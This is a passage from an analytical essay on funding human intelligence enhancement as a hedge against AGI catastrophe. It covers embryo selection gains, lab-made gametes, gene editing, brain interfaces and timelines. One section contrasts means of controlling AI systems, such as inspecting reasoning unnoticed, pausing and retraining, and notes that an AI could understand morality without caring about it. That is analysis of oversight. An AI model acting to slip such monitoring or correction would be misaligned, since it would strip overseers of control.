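Benson-Tilsen shares Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that human progress in science and medicine would weaken the case for AGI. If millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases, he argues, AI companies would find it harder to publicly justify the risk of building AGI. This could begin before many enhanced children had grown up, if voters came to believe that human researchers would soon deliver the same benefits. He also expects a richer society to have more resources for monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties, and he cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, more leisure and less war. That trend doesn't settle the matter, because industrial wealth has also paid for the data centres and research that make AGI possible.

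A critic who commented on *New cause area* objected that a shortage of clever humans isn't why people want AGI. In the critic's view, people build AGI because they think they can and expect it to be cheaper than the smartest people, easier to control and available much sooner. Another commenter doubted that society would give up AGI even if people learned they could manage without it. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was "quite uncertain on this point" and wanted someone to study the conditions under which AI researchers would stop pursuing AGI.

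The critic is probably right about individual companies. Software that can do a scientist's job and costs little to copy would be very valuable no matter how many brilliant scientists there were. Benson-Tilsen's argument is more plausible for governments and voters, who have to weigh benefits to the public against a risk to everyone. But enhancement could also make the race more urgent. In part 2, Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI companies might hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them. A government might also hurry if a rival country had enhancement and refused to share it.

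### Faster progress towards AGI

Both essays respond to the objection that many enhanced people would work on making AI more capable. Benson-Tilsen divides this work into "Red" research, which scales up proven methods with large training runs, and "Blue" research, which looks for fundamentally new ideas. He guesses that enhancement would directly speed up Blue research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Blue research is also harder to regulate, since people can do it with ordinary computers, while Red research needs large data centres, which are easy to detect. But Red research has the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people.

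Alignment research might benefit less from additional talent than AI development would. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel, quickly see which ones work and combine the successful ideas. According to Benson-Tilsen, alignment researchers often make progress by learning why whole classes of solutions fail, and newcomers have to understand those failures before they can contribute much. He compares this to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that several natural approaches can't succeed. He adds that alignment requires more patience, humility and judgement, which correlate less with IQ than technical problem-solving does.

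Enhancement could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still leave the world no safer. Suppose that, at the present pace, AGI needs 30 more years of work and alignment needs 60. If enhanced people double the speed of both, AGI takes 15 years and alignment takes 30, so AGI still comes first. To reverse the order, they would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as AGI. The worse alignment's present position, the more enhancement has to favour it, which is a difficulty for Benson-Tilsen, who thinks that position is very bad.

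The best reply concerns people at the extremes of ability. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment gains most from extremely able people, while AI development also gains from large numbers who are merely very bright. Even a small enhancement programme could change the first number dramatically without much affecting the second. Imagine 100,000 enhanced people with an average IQ of 145 and the normal spread around it:

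| | People alive now | Enhanced people added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ above 160 | about 250,000 | about 16,000 | 6 per cent |
| IQ above 190 | about 8 | about 135 | about 17 times the present number |

If people with an IQ of 160 can advance AI but only people at 190 can solve alignment, such a programme strongly favours alignment. The calculation depends on ability following a bell curve far beyond the range that tests can measure. It also does not account for where the 135 people would work, and one of them might discover the missing idea that makes AGI possible.

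In part 1 Benson-Tilsen answers differently, saying that if society directs clever people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it will also take brainpower. He suspects some critics of insincerity because they say that society turns intelligence to bad ends but don't devote themselves to fixing it. This is unpersuasive, because a donor can decline to send more people into a system that misuses them without having a plan to repair it. And if every harm caused by intelligence is a reason for more intelligence, no evidence could count against enhancement.

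Enhancement may not speed up regulation as much as research. Benson-Tilsen points out that regulators need time to understand a danger and negotiate over it, and most of them would have been born too early to be enhanced. AI researchers might then get so far ahead that regulators lost control of them, as sometimes happens with tax evasion and online piracy. He replies that if enhancement becomes widely available, it also strengthens the majority who want dangerous research restrained. That would help only after enhanced people were common enough to hold public office and run regulatory agencies.

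Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this difficulty by calling for governments to shut down frontier AI development first. They say in the supplement that enhancement isn't "a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even people more able than Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough in an arms race. They want many enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the problem. Their argument therefore gives less support to a donor who expects no halt in AI development.

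### Misaligned people and misaligned machines

Enhanced people might also be dangerous themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is modest because humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Modestly enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as other humans, whereas an AI that talks like a person might have entirely different drives.

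*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) makes the opposite case. The essay uses "biosingularity" for a period of extremely rapid progress driven by genetically enhanced humans. It compares the means of control that people have over AI with those they would have over such humans:

| | AI systems | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Developers know the learning method and the training data | Nobody knows how the brain learns or forms values |
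| Monitoring | Developers can inspect a model's reasoning without its knowledge | Brain scans reveal little, and the person notices them |
| Upbringing | Developers control the training environment | Children find their own information and may reject what adults teach |
| Correction | Developers can pause, edit, retrain or restore an earlier version | People can do almost none of this to a brain |
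| Copying | Developers can copy one well-behaved model | Every person is different |
| Experiments | Developers can train and compare many models | The results take about 20 years |

The essay adds that humans are already known to be selfish, and that power often corrupts them. It raises the question of what society would do if 10 per cent of a generation turned out to be brilliant psychopaths plotting to take over. Parents could try to select for kindness as well as intelligence, but geneticists would have to know how genes affect character. According to the essay, this is at least as hard as working out how training shapes an AI, and the data are worse. Better neuroscience might make enhanced people easier to monitor, but it might also let someone build AGI by copying the brain's methods.

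The table is strong evidence in AI's favour only if developers can understand what they inspect and their corrections last. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt both, and expect superintelligent minds to be incomprehensible to the people who train them. The essay anticipates this objection by arguing that language models can learn human morality, because it is largely cultural and passes between people through language, and that they already show a good grasp of it. But both AIs and humans can understand morality without caring about it, as a confidence trickster understands honesty, and nobody has observed the motives of either an enhanced population or a superintelligent AI.

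Much of the disagreement is about scale. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine researchers with just enough extra ability to design a safe AI. The essay describes spending a trillion dollars a year, which would produce 10 million enhanced people annually at a guessed cost of $100,000 per child. That is about as many people as are born in China each year. A small team of researchers would age and need sleep, they couldn't copy themselves, and their colleagues could check their work. Ten million people a year could eventually dominate the economy, leaving everyone else dependent on their goodwill. A donor who wants only a small team can't assume that the number of enhanced people will stay small, especially if Benson-Tilsen is right that everyone should have access to the technology.

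Values could also change as intelligence grows. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argued that nobody knows how to make a mind, human or AI, more intelligent while keeping its preferences the same. The problem is most direct for adults, because an implant or drug might alter their working brains and existing values. An enhanced child would have no earlier values to lose and would learn its values from family and society, like any other child. A generation of enhanced children might still reject its parents' values. But the essay on the biosingularity notes that most past societies would see modern values as a disaster, so this counts against enhancement only if enhancement makes the change faster or worse.

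A narrower worry is that genes for intelligence might also affect other traits. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that many of these genes are associated with introversion and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so selecting for IQ might produce people who are less happy and less cooperative. Benson-Tilsen replied that he knew of a slight positive correlation between IQ and autism, about 0.2, but that other psychiatric conditions tend to go with lower IQ. He cited a genetic analysis of 269,867 people by Jeanne Savage and colleagues, and added that parents could select against unwanted traits at the same time. He gave a reasonable answer about illness, but little information about honesty or restraint. Correlations within the normal range also might not hold for people far outside it.

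### Wisdom, character and power

In part 2, Benson-Tilsen compares enhanced people to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The child would be very dangerous without an adult's self-control, but fairly safe with it. A programme that raised IQ without raising wisdom might leave humanity in a similar position. One commenter considered this the best argument against enhancement, because IQ tests already exist, but developing a comparable test for wisdom and collecting the data would take too long.

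Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, hopes to increase wisdom, strategic ability and deep empathy as well as IQ. But he concedes in part 2 that traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase, and that in practice "intelligence" will mean IQ. He told the commenter that good ideas from the surrounding culture, combined with some extra intelligence, could also make people wiser. If so, the education and company of enhanced children would matter as much as their genes.

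The first parents to use enhancement might not be typical. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people who ignore the reasons for caution may also be overconfident or contemptuous of rules, and may enlist their children in their own causes. The children might then face hostility from others and become reckless or antisocial in response. They might also trust their own judgement too much because they were the cleverest people they knew. If the technology became cheap and common, its users would be more varied, but early users would still have a head start of some years.

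It isn't clear whether enhanced people would be better or worse off as a close community. In part 1 Benson-Tilsen speculates that some gifted children are drawn to AI because they grow up isolated and prefer ambitious projects that they can do alone. With more children like themselves around, they might do science together instead of trying to build an AI to do it. In part 2 he considers the danger that such a group would share the same errors and persuade a trusting public to let it build AGI.

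Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it is reasonable to worry about enhanced people grabbing power. They think the problem is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent slowly and work in an institution with good incentives. These conditions are easier to meet by enhancing adults than through reprogenetics, because nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic. An alignment institute could select people enhanced as embryos for good character once they had grown up, but it would have no control over those it rejected, who could go to work for an AI company.

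### How hard is alignment?

Whether enhancement is worth its risks depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is without it. Let *p* be that likelihood, *h* the share of those catastrophes that enhancement would prevent, and *d* the share of otherwise safe futures that it would ruin, for example by speeding up AGI. Enhancement then changes the chance of a good outcome by *ph* − (1 − *p*)*d*. The table uses invented values of 10 per cent for *h* and 1 per cent for *d*, and assumes that the enhanced people have grown up in time.

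| Chance of catastrophe without enhancement | Catastrophes prevented | Safe futures ruined | Net change in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 points | 0.1 points | +8.9 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | +4.5 points |
| 10% | 1.0 point | 0.9 points | +0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.95 points | −0.45 points |

Enhancement therefore offers less to someone who thinks today's researchers will probably solve alignment, because there are fewer catastrophes for enhanced people to prevent and more safe futures for them to ruin. With these values, enhancement does more harm than good when the original risk is below about 9 per cent. For a donor who thought *h* and *d* were equal, the risk would have to be above 50 per cent for enhancement to help.

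The same reasoning applies to people who expect AI systems to help with alignment. If those systems can do research that humans can check, they supply much of the extra brainpower that enhancement is meant to provide, without the wait for children to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* suggested making AI safe first, then using it to develop enhancement more quickly and carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is impossible because nobody could check the AI's alignment work. A donor can fund enhancement without fully agreeing with them, but the more confident the donor is that people can check that work, the lower *p* becomes.

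A very pessimistic view of alignment doesn't automatically favour enhancement either, because if alignment is too hard even for enhanced people, *h* is small unless they can reduce the danger in some other way. Benson-Tilsen has become so pessimistic about alignment that he isn't sure whether enhanced people's main contribution would be to solve it or to find a different way to make the world safe. He still thinks the next dollar does much more good in enhancement, or in support for a global ban on AGI research, than in alignment research, though he calls this controversial. A political solution would require enhanced people to persuade AI researchers and governments to stop, and Benson-Tilsen thinks some of the skills needed for this have little to do with IQ.

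## How far could human intelligence be raised, and how soon?

Any benefit from enhanced researchers depends on how able they are and when they start work. Parents can already pay for embryo selection, which adds a few IQ points at best. Methods that might produce geniuses rely on laboratory techniques that don't yet work in humans, and most would also require waiting for a child to grow up.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

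The company Herasight screens IVF embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as for disease (NPR, 2026). Parents choose among embryos whose DNA has not been altered, so the gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how accurately the screening predicts those differences.

The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is the product of three numbers:

gain = *i* × *s* × *r*

- *i* is the average advantage of the best of *n* embryos, in standard deviations. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
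- *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of genetic values for IQ among full siblings, in IQ points.
- *r* is the predictor's accuracy, meaning the correlation among siblings between the score and the true genetic value. A perfect predictor has an *r* of 1 and a useless one has an *r* of 0.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They took *s*, the standard deviation of genetic differences in IQ among a couple's embryos, to be 7.5 points. This assumes that inherited differences account for half the variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and so a variance of 225, of which the genetic half is 112.5. The genetic variance among full siblings is half of that, or 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard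 deviations above the mean, so selection with a perfect predictor would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom got the same answer by simulating ten million couples.

Real predictors are far from perfect. Researchers test them on adult siblings by checking whether the sibling with the higher genetic score also does better on an intelligence test. Comparing strangers can make a predictor look more accurate than it is, because a score may pick up differences in upbringing or ancestry that correlate with the genes. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a comparison of the companies in this market, treats the sibling test as especially important for them because their product is a comparison of genomes from one family.

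The best within-family result published since 2025 comes from a company that uses its predictor commercially. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, a difference of one standard deviation in the predictor's score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. The test has only 13 questions, and people's results vary when they retake it, so the company corrected for this noise. It also studied 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten. Its combined, corrected estimate is 0.448.

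This number has to be converted before it goes into the formula, because it relates the score to ability, which genes only partly determine, whereas *r* relates the score to genetic value. If genes account for half the variance in ability, *r* is 0.448 divided by the square root of 0.5, or about 0.63. The gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 7.5 × 0.63, or about 7.3 points. Without the correction for noise, *r* is 0.50 and the gain is 5.8 points.

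| Embryos | Average advantage of the best (*i*) | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with the best published accuracy | The same, uncorrected for test noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 12.2 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to 1,000 only about doubles the gain from selection, and few couples get even ten. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calls ten healthy embryos "already quite optimistic".

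Gusev is sceptical of the whole enterprise, but he and the company roughly agree on how large the gain could be. Based on a 2022 study of siblings, he assumed that a predictor of this kind could explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, which would give a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. For comparison, he notes that one person's score changes by an average of 8 points between two tests taken 30 days apart. The best public predictor at the time explained only 4.9 per cent, or about 3.6 points. The company's uncorrected result is equivalent to 12.6 per cent, just under Gusev's ceiling, and correcting for test noise would raise both figures. It is unclear whether anyone has really come so close to the maximum.

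Outsiders can't check the reported accuracy because the company kept its method secret. All three journal reviewers initially asked for the full details. When the company refused, two accepted its reasons and one strongly recommended rejection. The journal published the paper with an editor's note that nobody could independently verify the reported accuracy. The company showed that a predictor built from public data behaves similarly within families, but that doesn't confirm the higher figure.

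Other estimates fall in the same range. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, estimated that choosing among ten embryos could gain at most 9 IQ points with predictors based on common variants, and about 3 with the best score of 2016. He relied on studies of unrelated people, which helps explain why his limit is higher than Gusev's. A news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society summarized an early calculation by Shai Carmi, a statistical geneticist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his colleagues as showing that embryo selection would not work very well for now. According to Gusev, Carmi's group also checked its formulas against real data from large families.

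Many couples would gain less than 7 points. The company trained its predictor on people of European ancestry, and the score had only 66 per cent of its usual effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American sample was small. A gain of 7.3 points would fall to 4.8 and 4.3 respectively. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to implant. In the podcast interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

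Nobody has yet tested these predictions on the children themselves. *PEStimate*, a paper about screening embryos for disease, notes that professional societies have criticised the practice because the scores are weak, the embryos are few and experiments can't validate the predictions. Testing IQ predictions directly would mean waiting for a large group of screened embryos to become children old enough to examine. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which studied breast cancer risk, found that embryos from the same couple usually differed only modestly. According to a February 2026 commentary in Live Science, there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before companies may sell it for this purpose.

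Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points above average, about 14 times the best estimate for selecting among ten embryos. If everyone alive had come from the best of ten embryos, a bell curve would put roughly one person in 27 billion at that level, so probably nobody would reach it. Better genetic data can't close this gap, because even selecting among 1,000 embryos with a perfect predictor would add less than a quarter of the 105 points. Parents would need many more rounds of selection, or some way to build a genome directly.

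### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Animal breeders achieve large changes by selecting over many generations, but a human generation takes about 25 years or more. Iterated embryo selection would avoid that wait by producing the generations in a laboratory. Researchers would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them to make the next batch. Only an embryo from the final batch would become a child. The EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with proposing the modern form of the idea in 2009 and says it could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations.

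If each round added another 7.3 points, five rounds would add 37, and a gain of more than 105 would take 15 rounds. With 100 embryos in each round, nine rounds would be enough for that gain. Both counts are too low, because selection gradually reduces genetic variation and the predictor becomes less reliable with each round. Many of the variants it measures don't affect the brain themselves but lie close to ones that do, and the reshuffling of DNA in each generation can separate the two.

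Benson-Tilsen favours a related technique he calls iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, and it shuffles a parent's two sets of chromosomes into one. If scientists could induce it in cells that grow well in a dish, they could pick the cells with the best polygenic scores, fuse them in pairs and start again, without making embryos at each step. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he estimates that this could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000. He divides that gain by three because the score captures only part of what determines IQ, which leaves 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

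A gain of 50 points would take an average couple's child to 150, still far short of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above the mean. But if the children had the normal spread around their higher average, about one in 8,000 would reach the target, or about 12 in a cohort of 100,000. Parents who were themselves far above average would improve the odds. On these figures, the technique could meet his goal only if many families used it. This fits the importance he attaches to scale in the *FAQ*, where he expects other necessary traits, such as persistence, to arise by chance in some of the children.

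Each of these techniques requires control over how human eggs or sperm develop, and researchers have made only the early stages of these cells. In June 2026 Conception, a company in Berkeley, said it had made the first early human egg cells from stem cells. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company turned blood cells into stem cells and guided them into forming "mini-ovaries", small balls of tissue containing the cells that become eggs and their supporting cells. The eggs are not mature. Conception's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, said that healthy mice had been born from eggs made this way, but that a lot of work remained before the company would consider clinical trials. When a woman asked him whether to delay freezing more of her eggs, he said that freezing was probably still a good idea.

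In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University used a different method. It replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with the nucleus of a skin cell, then forced the egg to discard half of its chromosomes so that a sperm could fertilise it. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana*, the team made 82 eggs. About 9 per cent developed into blastocysts, the stage at which clinics usually transfer an embryo, and all the embryos had chromosome errors that would prevent a healthy birth. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would use up a donated egg each time, so it wouldn't provide the thousands of eggs that repeated selection needs.

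Lab-made sperm has reached a similar stage. *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, a news item from the European Animal Research Association, describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers combined reprogrammed human and macaque cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted the tissue into live mice. The reprogrammed cells became spermatogonia, an early stage in sperm production, and some began the division that would eventually produce sperm, but none matured fully.

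Benson-Tilsen considers the main obstacle to be the epigenome, the set of chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry particular marks that an embryo needs to develop, and cells kept in a dish for a long time can lose them. So a genome with an excellent score could still fail to produce a healthy baby. Each extra round of selection or editing in the laboratory would make this problem worse.

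Nobody knows whether the genetic effects would keep adding up so far outside the normal range. A commenter on the *FAQ* argued that they might not, and that side effects would take decades to measure. Gusev describes an odd result that supports some caution. A 2022 analysis of IQ in UK Biobank separated the effect of variants a person inherited from the association between that person's test results and variants only their parents carried. The two were negatively correlated (−0.59), as if inheriting a variant improved a person's results but having a parent who carried it worsened them. Gusev doubts that this is a real biological effect and thinks it more likely that the studies contain some distortion researchers don't yet understand, which could also have affected the scores.

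The company with the high-accuracy predictor looked for harm in a sample of nearly 6,000 American children and found little. Higher scores went with fewer symptoms of attention disorder and psychosis, and slightly fewer autistic traits. This is reassuring about gains of 5 or 10 points, but it is much weaker evidence about gains of 50, because hardly any of the children had such extreme scores. Benson-Tilsen himself expects users to stop at a few standard deviations for safety, since pushing any trait too far could cause illness. His examples include too large a brain and too fast a metabolism.

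### Selecting chromosomes and editing embryos

A person has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes, one from each parent, and passes on a random mixture of the two. In chromosome selection, laboratory workers would instead identify the better copy in each pair and assemble a sperm, egg or embryo from those copies.

A rough calculation suggests that selecting chromosomes could be much stronger than choosing an embryo. Each parent passes on one copy from each of 23 chromosome pairs, and these 46 selections together produce the spread of 7.5 points among siblings. If every chromosome matters equally, each selection contributes a spread of 7.5 ÷ √46, or 1.1 points. Always getting the better copy gains about 0.8 times that amount on average, or 0.88 points. Over 46 selections, this adds up to 41 points with a perfect predictor and about 26 with the best published accuracy. Selecting only the father's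 chromosomes would give half as much, or about 13 points at the published accuracy.

Chromosomes taken from natural sperm would already have the right epigenetic marks, so chromosome selection might avoid the main problem with stem cells. The difficulty is mechanical. Researchers would have to identify individual chromosomes, move them and put a complete set into one cell without damaging it. In a discussion of *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, Benson-Tilsen thought selecting sperm chromosomes was about as likely to work within a couple of years as altering the stem cells that produce sperm. But he thought growing eggs and sperm by more natural steps was more robust and would quite likely work eventually. Writing as TsviBT, he still lists chromosome transfer and the basic physics of individual chromosomes among the research he would like to fund, so the proposal still needs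 experiments.

Embryo editing would change the DNA itself, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts or alters DNA at a chosen place. It could introduce useful variants that neither parent carries. A single edit might prevent a disease caused by one faulty gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect. If the average edit added 0.3 IQ points, an invented but generous figure, a gain of 50 points would need about 170 edits in the same embryo.

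Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. Selection can use a variant that lies near the one affecting the brain, because an embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, but editing only the nearby variant has no effect. The edits may also miss some of the embryo's cells or damage DNA elsewhere. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the births in China of the first known children from edited embryos. He had tried to copy a natural variant of a single gene, but the changes in the children's DNA did not match it.

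Scientists could avoid some of these problems by editing stem cells instead. They could make a few changes, check the DNA, discard any damaged cells and repeat. Benson-Tilsen includes this among the methods he thinks could produce strong enhancement. But the edited cell would still have to become an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so the method couldn't be used until reproductive biology had made the same advances that repeated selection requires.

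### From a grant to a working adult

A grant made in 2027 would first fund research, and the results would then have to pass safety tests and win approval before the first pregnancy. The following table gives a fast and a slow timeline for a strong form of reprogenetics. The timings are illustrative, except for the length of pregnancy.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
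| Funder makes the grant | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Research yields cells that seem fit for a pregnancy | 2032 | 2042 | Yes, perhaps greatly |
| Regulators allow the first use | 2036 | 2050 | In part |
| First children are born | 2037 | 2051 | No |
| They begin productive research | 2052, aged 15 | 2076, aged 25 | Very little |
| Total delay | 25 years | 49 years | |

The fast case is optimistic. Paula Amato, a co-author of the Oregon study, estimated in 2025 that the work would take at least ten years to benefit infertile patients (Observador, *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais*, 2025). Her colleague Shoukhrat Mitalipov also said at least a decade. Those estimates are for making a healthy egg, and strong enhancement would also need repeated selection, chromosome engineering or many edits. Countries that ban altering embryos would take longer to approve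 enhancement, or might never approve it.

Fifteen is also very young for a researcher. Benson-Tilsen says growing up would take at least 15 or 20 years, and his critics say 20 to 25. Terence Tao, a famous child prodigy in mathematics, received his doctorate at about 20. A brilliant teenager might solve a well-defined mathematical problem, but AI safety also requires judgement about which problems matter, and a newcomer has to learn earlier work. Few enhanced children would probably be born at first, so an organisation that wanted hundreds of enhanced researchers would have to wait longer.

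Embryo selection does not have to wait for research and approval. If parents choose an embryo in late 2026, the child could be born in 2027 and start work between 2042 and 2052. But that child would be only a few IQ points above the couple's average, so embryo selection may benefit AI research mainly by giving experience and income to companies working on stronger methods.

AI could help most with the research. Better software could improve polygenic scores, design molecular tools and suggest which signals to give stem cells at each stage. The company Conception already produces thousands of mini-ovaries and compares how they develop, and AI could analyse the results and plan the next batch. Benson-Tilsen argues that reprogenetics is well suited to rapid research because scientists can quickly test most stem-cell techniques in animals. He adds that researchers don't have to raise a child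 to find out which genes are associated with intelligence, since billions of people already provide the evidence.

His argument covers the choice of genes but not the safety of the procedure. A new way of making eggs might cause heart defects, infertility or a disease that appears at 30, and data on people conceived normally can't rule that out. Researchers can run many experiments at once, but cells take weeks or months to mature. A macaque takes several years to reach breeding age, and a careful regulator might want to see its offspring too. If the regulator then allowed a handful of human births and waited five years to examine the children before permitting more, AI could shorten only the analysis of the medical data.

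The time AI could save is therefore limited. If AI cut the research time by 80 per cent, the total delay would fall from 25 years to 21 in the fast case and from 49 to 37 in the slow one. Even if research and approval took no time after a grant in 2027, the first enhanced children would be born in 2028 and could not start AI research until they were 15 to 25 years old, between 2043 and 2053.

### Would adult methods be faster?

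Enhancing adults would remove the longest delay. A trained AI safety researcher could have a treatment, recover and return to the same problem. The gain could also add to ability that is already rare. Someone four standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 30,000, would reach seven with a gain of three. A funder who thinks 2043 is too late has good reason to consider adult enhancement first.

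If a small chemical change made people more intelligent without any drawback, it would probably have evolved already. Writers on enhancement call this Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. There are exceptions, because modern people have resources that their ancestors lacked. For example, a brain that used far more energy would have been a liability in a famine but would be a minor inconvenience to someone with plenty of food. Even so, Benson-Tilsen dismisses existing stimulants, brain training and similar techniques as far too weak.

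Adult gene editing would put IQ-raising variants into a living person's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is a gain of two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That is several times what embryo selection offers, and it might be enough for people who are already exceptional. Unlike an embryo, an adult could also consent to the risk.

Advocates of raising intelligence by editing genes in the brain have consulted biologists with doctorates in stem cells, gene therapy and genetics. They reported that many of the biologists were sceptical but that none could identify a step that definitely wouldn't work. The biologists mainly doubted that the editor could get into the brain and that it could make many edits in one cell. The advocates hope that scientists working on inherited brain disorders such as Huntington's disease will solve the delivery problem. A critic replied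 that the advocates had presented the biologists' views favourably, and that they had in effect said the method probably wouldn't work.

The critic's reading is more natural, because a plan can fail even if no step is provably impossible. Progress on Huntington's disease would help, but treating it means changing one gene, and reaching the parts of the brain it damages most may be enough. Enhancement would need many edits in a large share of the brain's tens of billions of neurons. The blood-brain barrier keeps out most large molecules, the immune system may attack whatever carries the editor, and each additional edit adds to the risk of damaging the cell's DNA.

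Brain development may be a harder problem than delivery, because a better delivery vehicle for the editor would not solve it. Some of the variants associated with intelligence probably act before birth or in childhood, when the brain is forming its long-range connections. By adulthood the brain has pruned many of those connections and stabilised others, and some of the relevant genes are no longer active, so inserting a variant at 30 can't have the effect it would have had at three. A child's brain also adjusts to genetic differences as it grows, while an adult brain has fewer ways to compensate for a sudden change. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, has asked for research into how large the gains in adults would be, and says he doubts they would be large.

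Brain interfaces use electrodes to record from and stimulate neurons. Controlling a computer through an implant, as Neuralink's patients do, doesn't make anyone better at thinking. Benson-Tilsen sees little promise in connecting the brain to ordinary software, because nobody knows what the software should compute. He is more interested in linking distant parts of one brain, since long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain and seems to matter for intelligence. Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, but it isn't clear that two linked people would be better at hard philosophical problems than two people talking.

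He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. He says current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so inserting a hundred times as many isn't safe. If each tenfold increase took four years, a million-connection implant would arrive in the mid-2030s, and researchers could only then test whether it made people more intelligent.

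Scientists have also proposed transplanting new neurons or returning adult brain cells to a more childlike state, but neither idea has a schedule that a donor could check. Some evidence suggests that human brain tissue grown in a dish can join the circuits of a rodent's brain. Benson-Tilsen thinks a useful transplant would need more than 100 million neurons, and nobody knows how to grow good enough ones or where to put them. Making adult neurons more childlike might disrupt memories and skills, or cause mental illness.

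Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to take decades, mainly because they would need a lot of trial and error. No dataset shows which changes make adults more intelligent, so researchers would have to try one, wait, test the volunteers and try again. Animal experiments would help little, because no good measure of animal intelligence carries over to people. The volunteers might get better at the tests through practice, or need years to learn to use their new abilities. Each round would therefore take months or years, and many would have to be done one after another.

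How soon adult enhancement could work depends heavily on the number of rounds it needs. Six rounds of two years each, starting in 2027, would finish in 2039, well before any child could contribute. Twelve rounds of three years would finish in 2063, later than the fast case for reprogenetics. At two years a round, adult methods would beat that fast case if they needed no more than 12 rounds. Benson-Tilsen's argument shows that adult enhancement might be slow, but not that it would be slower than raising a generation. It does establish that nobody has a specific adult method backed by good evidence, so adult enhancement is much more likely than reprogenetics to never work.

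He also says that adult methods lack the commercial momentum of reprogenetics, which benefits from demand for IVF and for healthy children. That is plausible for brain editing and transplants, but less convincing for brain interfaces, which have attracted far more investment than the embryo companies. However, a brain interface company can succeed by selling implants to patients without trying to make healthy people more intelligent.

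Benson-Tilsen says he could easily be wrong about adult methods. He would probably leave reprogenetics to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, if one existed, because it could run several lines of research at once with enough scientists and volunteers. SFF's enhancement round could not fund a project of that size, but it could pay for a study of whether the adult brain still responds to the relevant genes, which would help donors judge whether a larger project was worth starting.

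## How does the expected date of AGI change the value of a slow project?

A grant for reprogenetics is unlikely to decide whether the technology ever exists, because fertility companies and stem-cell laboratories are already working on parts of it. But it may make the technology arrive sooner. Suppose that enhanced researchers would find a way to prevent an AI catastrophe *T* years from now without the grant, and *d* years earlier with it. There are three possibilities:

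- AGI arrives before year *T* − *d*. The researchers are too late with or without the grant.
- AGI arrives after year *T*. They are in time with or without it.
- AGI arrives between those two years. They are in time only because of the grant.

The grant therefore matters only in the third case, and a survival curve gives the probability of that case. For each future year *t*, *S*(*t*) is the probability that AGI has not yet arrived. If a donor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of no AGI by year 30 and a 25 per cent chance of none by year 35, the chance that it arrives between those years is 5 per cent. Two more factors complete the calculation:

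value of the grant = [*S*(*T* − *d*) − *S*(*T*)] × chance that the technology averts catastrophe × grant's share of the speed-up

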